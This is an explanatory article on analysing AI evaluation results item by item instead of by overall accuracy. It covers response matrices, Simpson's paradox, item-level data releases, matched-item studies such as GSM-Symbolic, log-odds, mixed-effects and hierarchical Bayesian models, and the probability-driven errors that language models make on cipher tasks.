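# Beyond overall accuracy: fine-grained analysis of how AI systems succeed and fail

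## What an accuracy score records and what it leaves out

Evaluators usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it a set of questions or tasks, marking each response, and reporting one figure for the whole set. That figure is most often accuracy, the proportion of responses marked correct. A set that many research groups use becomes a benchmark, and leaderboards rank systems by their scores on it. Fine-grained analysis examines the individual responses to find out where a system succeeds and fails, and what the successes and the failures each have in common. Most of its methods come from psychology and educational testing theory, where researchers have long inferred what people can do from their right and wrong answers.

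### The response matrix

An item is one question or task in a test. Suppose that evaluators give the same J items to several systems and enter the results in a table with one row per system and one column per item, writing 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This table is the response matrix. If $x_{ij}$ stands for the entry of system i on item j, the accuracy of system i is the average of its row:

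$$\text{accuracy}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} x_{ij}$$

An aggregate score is a single number computed from many item results, and accuracy is the most common one. The column averages are also useful. Each is the share of systems that solved an item, which roughly indicates how easy the item was for them.

Here is an invented matrix for three self-driving cars that each make the same eight journeys, with 1 for a safe journey.

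| | Clear 1 | Clear 2 | Clear 3 | Clear 4 | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Car 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 62.5% |
| Car 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 62.5% |

The 62.5% figure comes from *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for a car on roads of varying straightness and visibility. It argues that such a figure is a poor description of how the car drives now and a poor guide to its next journey. Car 1, for example, never fails in clear weather but fails on three foggy journeys out of four, so its operator can avoid failures by not driving it in fog. That rule would not make Car 2 safe, because it fails in both conditions. Burnell and colleagues draw the same contrast between a car that struggles only on winding roads in heavy fog and a car that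 copes with any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. Cars 2 and 3 have the same success rates even when split by weather (three safe journeys out of four in the clear, two out of four in fog), yet they mostly fail on different journeys.

Five successes in eight results can occur in 56 different patterns. For a test of 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, there are more than $10^{215}$ possible patterns. Most of the differences between them don't matter, but some determine whether a system is fit for use.

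The same paper gives a real example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019 in which developers entered software agents that had to find rewards in a simulated arena, on tasks modelled on animal experiments. Burnell and colleagues took the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks and sorted them by the size and distance of the reward. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and failed in the cases one would expect. Sparklemotion's failures were not related to size or distance, but it did better when the reward was to its left than to its right, which should make no difference.

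### How the mix of items decides the ranking

Sort the items of a test into kinds, and accuracy turns out to be a weighted average. If a share $w_k$ of the items belongs to kind k, and the system gets a proportion $a_k$ of those right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

The proportions $a_k$ describe the system. The weights $w_k$ come from whoever put the test together.

If system A solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, and system B solves 85% and 60%, which one scores higher depends on the mix of items in the test. On a test of 800 easy and 200 hard items, A leads by 82% to 80%. On a test with 500 of each, B leads by 72.5% to 62.5%, although neither system has changed. The two tie when easy items make up three quarters of the test, and A leads when the share is higher. A firm whose work is 90% routine therefore has good reason to prefer A, while a firm that needs help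 with its hardest problems should choose B.

A plain average over unlike tasks is also a choice of weights, though few people think of it that way. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its leaderboard averages across tasks, so a task about sports counts for as much as a task about causal reasoning. As a partial remedy for the Animal-AI data, *Not a Number* proposes computing the success rate within each combination of reward size and distance, then averaging those rates. This stops a combination from counting for more just because the organisers ran more trials of it. But a combination with a single trial then counts for as much as one with twenty, and the method cannot supply rates for combinations that were never tested. In this competition, most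 rewards lay at middling distances, and some ranges of distance had none.

A stranger reversal is possible when two systems have attempted different tasks. Systems C and D have each completed 1,000 jobs:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 95 of 100 (95%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |
| System D | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

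C is more accurate than D on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall accuracy is thirty points lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because nine tenths of C's tasks were hard, while nine tenths of D's were easy.

This reversal cannot happen with a complete response matrix. Both systems then face the same items, so their weights are the same, and the difference between their accuracies is $\sum_k w_k (c_k - d_k)$, where $c_k$ and $d_k$ are their success rates on kind k. If C is ahead on every kind, no term of that sum is negative, and C must be ahead overall. The reversal requires the two systems to have different weights, which means the matrix has blanks, as records of everyday use do in large numbers. If users send their hardest jobs to the system they trust most, its logged success rate will fall as a result. Applying the same mix of tasks to both systems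 corrects for this. With half easy and half hard tasks, C scores 72.5% and D scores 65%. But this requires someone to have labelled the tasks by difficulty, and difficulty to be the right feature to label. A hidden third feature could reverse the comparison again.

### Constructs, performance and competence

Accuracy on a fixed set of items measures how a system did on those items, but readers of a benchmark usually want to know something broader, such as whether the system can reason deductively. Psychologists call what a test is meant to measure its construct, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, define as a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly. A system's score on a test is its performance, and the underlying ability that testers hope to infer from the score is its competence. Linguists made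 this distinction familiar in the 1960s with the example of a speaker who knows the grammar of a language perfectly but still makes slips.

Part of the gap between the two is chance. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a study of how people learn to sort things into categories, treat competence as a probability: a learner with a competence of 0.54 gets 54% of trials right in the long run. Scores on short tests can be far from competence. Someone who guesses between two answers has about an 11% chance of getting at least five out of six trials right. Longer tests narrow the range of likely scores, but it can still be wide. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to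 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

Adding more items reduces that uncertainty but does not close the systematic gaps. *Not a Number* describes an agent that reaches its reward in half of 100 navigation trials. The testers then add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If it passes all of these, its success rate rises from 50% to 95%, though it navigates no better than before.

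Performance can also exceed competence when a system can answer the test items without the ability they are meant to measure. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. The *Science* article by Burnell and colleagues cites an image classifier that sorted pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse" with excellent accuracy, but relied on the background and on watermarks that named the picture's source. Performance can also fall short of competence, since a model may work out the right answer but write it in a form that the marking program rejects.

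Jiang and colleagues found a likely case of the first sort in bAbI, an old benchmark for language models. One of its tasks is meant to test basic deduction. One item says, in part, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers sorted about 1,000 such items into three clusters according to which models tended to get them right. All the items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" into another, while "mouse" and "cat" shared the third. Skill at deduction should not depend on which animal is the answer. The models seem to have differed partly in how readily they named a particular animal, perhaps because wolves are the usual thing to fear. The clustering raises a question that the accuracy scores alone would not have raised, which is how much of the score came from deduction. It cannot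 answer that question, so the researchers are right to claim only a potential misalignment between the test and the skill it is meant to measure.

### The older quarrel over averages in psychology

Psychologists argued about averages long before language models existed. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces the complaint to Krechevsky in the 1930s, who held that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying the individual as an individual. William Estes made the classic statement of the problem in 1956. When psychologists train a group of people or animals and plot the average success in each session, they usually get a smooth, rising curve. According to Smith and Ell, Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, so researchers generally cannot use it to determine the shape of any individual's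 curve.

Smith and Ell illustrated the warning with a simulation of 50 learners, each given 100 blocks of six trials. Every learner performed near chance, at about 50%, until a moment of insight, and then got nearly everything right. The learners differed only in the block where the insight came. Their average rose gradually from beginning to end, although no learner had improved gradually. Smith and Ell then used an older method, the backward learning curve, which lines the learners up at the block where each one reached a fixed standard and averages from there in both directions. The sudden jump reappeared. People who learned to sort patterns by a simple rule showed it too, going in one experiment from 56% correct before the turning point to 97% after it. Lining people up this way can itself create a jump, because a block just before the turning point cannot, by definition, be a good one.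 Smith and Ell checked for this with further simulations and concluded that essentially the whole rise was genuine.

Averaging can also distort a curve in subtler ways. If one learner halves her errors with every session and another cuts his by 10%, each improves at a constant rate. But if both start with an error of 1, their average error falls to 0.70, 0.53 and then 0.43, which is a drop of 30% in the first session, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The average therefore makes their improvement appear to slow down. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites an extensive simulation study from 2001 in which averaging tended to produce slowing curves like this, whatever the shape of the individual ones. Averaging can also distort curves that don't show change over time. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* plots the errors of five people against the difficulty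 of the problems. All five curves rise at the same rate but at different levels of difficulty, and their simple average doesn't look like any of them.

An accuracy score is ambiguous in a similar way to Estes's curves, because it averages over items as they averaged over learners. An accuracy of 50% could equally come from a system that gets each item right on half of its attempts, one that always solves half of the items and never solves the rest, or one that switches between a good strategy and a bad one.

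In a 1964 paper on the consistency of listeners' judgments, the hearing researcher David Green called for a "molecular" psychophysics that would aim to predict a listener's answer to one particular burst of sound. He wanted it to complement the existing "molar" psychophysics, in which experiments on detecting faint tones in noise mostly reported averages, such as the percentage of correct responses over hundreds of trials. Predicting individual answers is much harder, but it can separate two theories that predict the same percentage correct and disagree about which bursts the listener will get wrong.

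Andrew Lampinen's essay *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* lists ways his training in cognitive science has helped him in AI research. One is in making sense of complicated behavioural data beyond "single summary statistics like overall accuracy". He thinks cognitive scientists are particularly good at understanding complex behaviour, and that their methods have usually been more useful to AI than their findings about the brain. One method he recommends is the mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates general effects while allowing for variation across items and prompts. His evidence is a handful of projects by himself and his colleagues, which he presents as a personal list. He does not measure how their contribution compares with what statisticians or software testers, for example, would have brought to the same data.

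### The case for reporting results item by item

The most prominent call for change came in April 2023, when Burnell and fifteen colleagues from computer science and psychology published their policy article in *Science*. They argue that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that the results on individual test items, which would help, are rarely available to anyone outside the team that ran the test.

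Their leading example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Researchers found that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They add that the same program would score much higher if it were tested only on light-skinned faces. In a second example, an AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital that looked only at the totals might replace its radiologists with the system, but the errors suggest that it would do better to use both.

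The article attributes the habit of reporting a single number to how the field works. Leaderboards and competitions reward the highest score, conferences allow little space or time, and most papers focus on a new technique and use experiments mainly to support it. Test sets are often random samples from large, poorly labelled collections, so researchers have no categories by which to break down the results. It cites a survey in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. That survey appeared in 2018, before the present generation of language models, so it is a poor measure of current practice.

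They ask benchmark designers to target specific abilities, systematically vary the features that could matter, and label every item with those features. They also ask researchers to break results down by feature, explain how they arrived at any average, and publish every recorded result for every system on every item, including response times and partial traces where these exist, along with the items' labels.

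The article acknowledges that labelling takes work and that deciding what to label takes expertise. Dividing the data into small groups also produces some differences by chance, so the authors advise using large and varied item sets, correcting statistically for multiple comparisons, and choosing features before looking at the results. A further limit is that a breakdown can reveal only patterns for which someone has a label. The failure in the face example came to light because someone had thought to sort the faces by skin type as well as by sex. No research team will think of every label in advance. Releasing item results is therefore the most valuable of the recommendations, because outsiders can add their own labels later, provided they can get the items.

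### How much item-level data is public now

The *Science* article named one good example, HELM, a broad benchmark of language models whose makers published the item results for every model they tested. Others have since done so in part. Jiang and colleagues mention Chatbot Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard among the large repositories, some of which release item-level details with little or no common structure. They write that other evaluators routinely discard item results after computing the totals, although every benchmark run produces them. OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* adds that the available results are in incompatible formats, so each new analysis begins with days of conversion or similar work.

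Jiang and colleagues built the OpenEval archive in response. It puts results from many benchmarks into one format, which records the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. By 2026 it held more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. If every model had answered every item, there would be about 71 million responses, so at most roughly 15% of the model-item pairs can be filled. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Averaging each model's scores across the whole archive would therefore compare models on different mixes of tasks, which is the condition for the reversal between C and D above. A sound comparison of two models has to use only the items that both answered.

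The archive does let researchers inspect the tests themselves. Jiang and colleagues looked at MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and at MMLU-Pro, which its designers had made harder and checked with experts. For each item, they computed the correlation between success on that item and success on the rest of the test. On a sound item, strong models do better than weak ones. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84, but a few others had correlations that were close to zero or negative, and on these some models that were strong elsewhere did worse than weaker ones. Such items may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. MMLU-Pro had fewer of them, as its designers intended, although expert review had not removed them all. A large share of its items had also become very easy for the 72 models in the sample, all released after June 2024. Different sets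 of models took the two tests, so the comparison between them is somewhat uncertain.

The position paper calls for such releases to become the default wherever law and ethics permit. The strongest objection is contamination, since public test items can end up in the training data of later models, and the test then measures memory. Jiang and colleagues reply that open records also help developers filter out test items and help outsiders detect cheating. They suggest holding some items back, vetting those who want access, or publishing after a delay, but concede that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work over time. ISED also presumes openness but is more cautious. It argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk, because developers can use released items to generate similar ones for training. Test sets that describe how to build weapons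 or break into computers should not be made public at all.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a response matrix does not have to contain the questions. Evaluators could publish the ones and zeros with a few labels per item, such as topic, length and difficulty, and keep the wording private. That would be enough to show that a car fails in fog or that a face classifier fails on dark-skinned women, but the bAbI finding depended on knowing that the answer was "wolf".

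## Which features of a problem change the chance of success

Breaking results down by label can show that a system fails more often on long questions than on short ones, but not whether length causes the failures. Long questions also tend to have more steps, rarer words and larger numbers, and any of these could be the cause. Experimental psychologists separate the effects of such features by writing items that differ in only one feature and by fitting regressions that estimate the effects of several features at once, and AI researchers now use both methods.

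### Matched items

Suppose evaluators write 100 maths problems, copy each one, and add an irrelevant sentence to the copy. A system solves 78 of the originals and 67 of the copies. The pairs fall into four groups:

| | Copy solved | Copy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 60 | 18 |
| Original failed | 7 | 15 |

In 75 pairs the two results agree, so those pairs are not evidence of an effect in either direction. If the sentence made no difference, the other 25 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur about 4% of the time. The same two scores on two unrelated sets of 100 problems would be weaker evidence, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time and one set might contain harder problems.

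The best-known AI study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 100 test problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems, and turned them into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem, all needing the same reasoning steps, and tested 25 language models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. For 21 of the models, the score on the original wording was towards the upper end of the scores on the new sets. The researchers suggest that one explanation is that the original problems had leaked into the training data.

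They also took the variation in scores between sets of 100 problems as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. This is weak evidence, because chance alone could produce a gap that large. The model averaged about 79%, and a system with a fixed 79% chance of solving each problem would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst of 50 such sets.

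Comparing the kinds of change gives better evidence. When the researchers changed only the names, average scores stayed close to those on the original problems. When they changed the numbers, scores fell further and varied more. The templates were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the numbers. Harder arithmetic could explain this, but the team kept the new numbers close to the original ranges and checked that the models could still do the sums.

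Adding a clause that did not affect the answer had the largest effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered Phi-3-mini's score by over 65%, and even the score of o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, fell significantly. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem first did not restore the stronger models' scores, though some weaker models improved a great deal.

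Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were instead reproducing steps from their training data. The experiment supports the claim that adding the irrelevant clause causes failures, but it doesn't establish why. Maths exercises rarely contain irrelevant facts, so a model could reason soundly from the mistaken assumption that every number is needed. The clause also makes the problem longer. Testing a second set of copies, each with an equally long but obviously irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

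*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) compares the original scores with those from a new run of the test. In the new run, all 15 open models did worse on the altered problems than on the original ones, with a median drop of 3.4 points. But the size of the drop changed between runs. It shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4 for one version of Gemma 2 9B and grew from 5.9 to 7.6 for Phi-3.5-mini. The models are small and of the same generation as those in the first study, so the comparison confirms the old result but does not show that it holds for the systems of 2025 and 2026. The 15 drops are also not independent confirmations, because every model faced the same 100 original problems. If the numbers in those problems happened to be slightly easier than their replacements, every model would tend to do worse on the altered versions.

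### Log-odds and the ceiling

Once researchers have measured an effect, they need a scale on which to compare it across systems and tasks. Percentage points are the obvious choice, but they run out at 100. A system that solves 95% of the easy items cannot gain ten points from any change. Regressions on right and wrong answers therefore usually work in log-odds. If the chance of success is p, the log-odds are

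$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, a chance of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2, and a chance of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. The scale has no upper or lower end, so a model can add effects together without ever predicting a chance above 100%. Adding 1.5 multiplies the odds of success by about 4.5 wherever the system starts, but what this does to accuracy depends heavily on the starting point:

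| Chance before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | −0.7 | 33% | 23 points |
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 32 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.7 | 98% | 8 points |
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 99.8% | 0.8 points |

The last row shows how a ceiling can hide an effect. On 100 items, the system would average about one error without the helpful feature and 0.2 with it, and no test of that length could detect the difference. An evaluator who saw 99% without the feature and 100% with it might conclude that the feature doesn't matter, even though its effect is as strong as in the second row.

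A ceiling can also make two systems appear to respond differently when they do not. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on another, as when clear wording helps a weak system more than a strong one. Suppose clear wording adds 1.5 log-odds for both. If the weak system starts at 50% and the strong one at 90%, the weak system gains 32 points and the strong one gains 8. On a chart of accuracies, the strong system would look only a quarter as sensitive to wording, but a regression in log-odds would find no interaction.

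Whether to use percentage points or log-odds depends on the question. Percentage points suit a company that pays for each mistake, because it cares about the number of mistakes. Log-odds are more useful to a researcher asking whether the same process is at work in both systems. The only interactions that appear on every scale are reversals, in which a feature raises one system's accuracy and lowers the other's. Claims that a new model is "less sensitive" to a feature therefore need checking if its accuracy has also risen.

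### A regression with items and prompts in it

A mixed-effects model combines features, items and prompts in one equation. For system i, item j and prompt k, a simple version is

$$\text{logit}\,P(x_{ijk}=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_{1j} + \beta_2 f_{2j} + u_j + v_k + s_i$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of success when everything else in the equation is zero. The values $f_{1j}$ and $f_{2j}$ are features of item j. For example, a feature might be 1 if the item contains an irrelevant clause and 0 if not. Each other $\beta$ is the change in log-odds for one unit of its feature, with the other features held constant. The item effect $u_j$ allows item j to be easier or harder than its features would predict. The terms $v_k$ and $s_i$ do the same for prompts and systems.

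For example, an intercept of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% chance of success. An irrelevant clause with an effect of −0.8 lowers the log-odds to 0.2 and the chance to 55%. If the item is also unusually hard, with $u_j = -1.2$, the log-odds fall to −1.0 and the chance to 27%. A prompt that suits the system, with $v_k = 0.3$, raises the chance to 33%.

The $\beta$ terms are fixed effects, which the model estimates separately. The item, prompt and system terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. It first estimates the spread of that distribution. An analyst can also let a feature's effect vary at random, which is sensible when an irrelevant clause might lower the chance of success on some problems but not others.

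Whether a factor should be fixed or random depends on whether the conclusions are meant to apply beyond the particular cases studied. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a study of environmental reporting in AI research, used language models to answer yes/no questions about 200 papers. Its regression has a fixed effect for each language model and each question, and a random effect for each paper. The conclusions can therefore extend to other papers of the same kind, but only for those questions and models. The study found no significant difference between four of the models and its reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but this is not evidence that they are equally good.

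The way a feature is coded changes what the coefficients mean. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated data in which a human and a language model grade the same answers. The paper codes the automatic grader as +1 and the human as −1, so the intercept is the average over both graders and the coefficient is half the difference between them. If the codes were 1 and 0 instead, the intercept would describe the human alone and the coefficient would be the whole difference. To test whether a grader favours its own answers, the paper adds an interaction, a term that applies only to particular combinations of grader and answering model. Without that term, a grader that scores all answers generously could look much the same as one that does so only for its own.

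### Why items count as a sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to an error he thought was widespread in research on language. Researchers would choose, say, 20 nouns and 20 verbs, time how quickly people recognised them, and conclude that people recognise nouns faster than verbs. Their statistics allowed for having tested only some people but not for having tested only some words, so the result might have held only for those 40 words. Clark argued that if a claim is about nouns and verbs in general, the analysis has to treat the words as a sample too.

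The error is easy to repeat in AI evaluation, because running a model again costs far less than writing a new item. Suppose a test has 20 items of each of two kinds, and within each kind the chances of success vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 30 points. An evaluator runs every item 100 times and treats the 4,000 results as independent. The difference in success rate between the two kinds then appears to have a standard error of at most 1.6 points. But the choice of items alone contributes a standard error of about 9.5 points, which more runs will not reduce. An evaluator who ignored it would report an interval six times too narrow. Matched pairs help here as well, because the two members of a pair share most of the variation in difficulty, and the shared part cancels out.

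By the same reasoning, GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 problems, but its effective sample size for claims about school maths in general is closer to 100.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways to calculate uncertainty and reports that methods which ignored the grouping of results gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between AI models. A simple alternative, resampling whole groups of results, accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. Mixed-effects models gave estimates of the effect of reasoning effort that were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Stability is useful only if the estimates are also accurate, and a statistical model with strong built-in assumptions can give stable estimates that are wrong.

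Prompts need the same controlled comparisons as test items. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, Lampinen describes a study, published with colleagues in 2022, of whether language models learn more from worked examples when an explanation follows each answer. Any improvement could have come from the longer prompt alone, so the study included two matched controls. One replaced the explanations with true statements that explained nothing, and the other attached the original explanations to the wrong problems. Explanations helped in a way that neither control did.

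The measurements in that study were clustered because the team combined several prompts with each explanation condition and used them on many tasks. Mixed models suited this design because they attribute some of the variation to tasks and some to prompts, which gives a more precise estimate of the explanations' effect. For example, if one prompt worked well in every condition, a mixed model would attribute that success to the prompt.

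### Partial pooling and HiBayES

Random effects also change the estimates for small groups of items. Suppose a system gets 70% right overall, and its true success rates on different topics vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. On one topic it gets 5 items out of 10 right. An analyst could take the 50% at face value or ignore the topic and use 70%. Partial pooling gives a weighted average of the two:

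$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{topic rate} + (1-w)\times \text{overall rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread between topics, n is the number of items in the topic, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result, about 0.21 for a success rate of 70%. With 10 items, w is 0.32 and the estimate is 63.5%. With 500 right out of 1,000, w is 0.98 and the estimate is 50.4%. The fewer the items, the more the estimate moves towards the average. Real mixed models make this adjustment in log-odds and estimate $\tau$ from the data.

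Pooling assumes that topics resemble each other, and researchers can test whether it improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices using a language model with novices using the internet, fitted some regressions that treated its five tasks separately and others that partially pooled them. The researchers compared the versions by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, and chose the partially pooled version, with a random effect for each participant's skill.

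Pooling can hide a real difference in a small group. The face classifier in the previous section failed on about a third of darker-skinned women. If the test had included only a dozen such women, pooling would have moved their estimated error rate towards everyone else's, and a reader might have missed the problem. Evaluators who use pooling to look for dangerous or unfair failures should report the raw counts beside the estimates.

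The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a software package around these methods. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework for data with several levels, in which repeated attempts belong to items, items to benchmarks, and benchmarks to broader domains. The regressions are Bayesian, meaning that they combine a stated range of plausible values for each quantity, called a prior, with the data to produce an updated range. They can produce usable estimates from fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which helps when one attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. However, the prior has more influence on the estimates when there are few results.

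In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use HiBayES to analyze the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimated success rates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Plain accuracy over all the items would be about 78%, while the HiBayES estimate of overall performance is about 65%, midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates performance. But the two figures differ only in how they weight the domains, and the regression does not show that coding should count for half the total.

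Their rule for declaring two models equal is also doubtful. They treat performance as equivalent when one model's 95% interval lies wholly inside the other's. With very few results, both intervals will be wide, so one may well contain the other only because there is so little data. Dubois and colleagues, at the same institute, recommend a safer test. The analyst first decides which differences are too small to matter, such as those between −0.18 and 0.18 log-odds, and declares equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that range. At an accuracy of 50%, 0.18 log-odds is between four and five percentage points.

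The framework's most useful addition is for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 such tasks, with ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary regression for counts does not predict this pattern. If every task had a 50% chance of success, ten successes or ten failures would occur on about one task in 500. The researchers therefore let each task have its own chance of success, drawn from a distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. This regression fitted the data better.

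The estimated coefficients show that more reasoning effort had a clear positive effect for OpenAI's o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. The comparison between regressions is weaker evidence, because the winning regression differed from the one without a term for reasoning effort in the shape of the task distribution too. Other evaluators have since used the package. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), for example, used it to check whether evaluations that end early lead to the same conclusions as full runs of 2,000 trials, with scores matched item by item.

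### Predicting errors from the training task

All these methods need someone to decide which features to test. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived theirs from a theory about how training shapes language models. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that the probability of text would therefore affect performance even on tasks where it should be irrelevant because a rule determines the one right answer. They predicted higher accuracy when the task is common on the internet, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text.

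Shift ciphers, which encode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, make good test material. A shift of 13, or rot-13, is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This answer is wrong, but it is fluent English and begins with a similar word.

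The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4, with the gaps also converted into log-odds:

| Task | Feature varied | More probable case | Less probable case | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer text | 51% | 13% | 38 | 1.9 |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer text | 97% | 53% | 44 | 3.4 |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% | 19 | 0.9 |
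| Encoding in rot-13 | Input text | 21% | 11% | 10 | 0.8 |

The effect of answer probability looks similar for ciphers and reversal when measured in percentage points, but it is much larger for reversal when measured in log-odds. At the top of its range, reversal accuracy is close to 100% and has little room to rise, which shrinks differences in percentage points.

There is a simple reason to expect such effects from a system that weighs evidence imperfectly. Let x be the coded message, a the right answer and b a tempting wrong one. Bayes' rule gives

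$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)} + \ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

The first term on the right measures how much better the right answer fits the message, and the second measures how much more likely that answer was before anyone saw the message. A perfect decoder rules out b as the source of x, so the first term is infinite and the second has no influence. If the decoder is uncertain about some letters, the first term is finite, and the decoder may choose a probable wrong answer over an improbable right one. The formula also makes the logarithm of a text's probability a natural predictor in a logistic regression.

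*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tried to separate several explanations that the first study had left mixed together. It again used shift ciphers and asked models to decode single words. The test strings all had seven letters that GPT-4 processes as exactly two chunks, so length and chunking could not explain any differences. The researchers sorted the strings into five groups by probability, from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and encoded them with all 25 possible shifts. The prompt told the models to work letter by letter, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 averaged 32% with chain-of-thought prompting and scored zero on most shifts without it.

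Varying the shift in a shift cipher helps separate the effect of practice from that of difficulty. A system that moves one letter at a time needs more steps for a larger shift. If it can move in either direction around the alphabet, however, a shift of 25 takes one step and a shift of 13, which is the most common in practice (rot-13), takes the most. If accuracy depended only on the number of steps, it should then be lowest at 13, whereas memorisation should make it peak there.

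GPT-4's results showed both patterns together. Its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again from 20 to 25 and spiked at 13. Changing the probability of the answer could move accuracy from 26% to 70%. Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's results with five predictors: the log-probability of the coded text, the log-probability of the answer, how often each shift occurs in a large collection of web text, the size of the shift, and the number of steps in whichever direction is shorter. The fitted curve followed the overall trend of the results. They conclude that the models' performance reflects both memorisation and a noisy, probabilistic form of genuine reasoning.

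A further test supports the second half of that conclusion. When the researchers posed the same task with numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was nearly perfect. It could do the arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters. An average cipher score would not have shown this gap between competence and performance.

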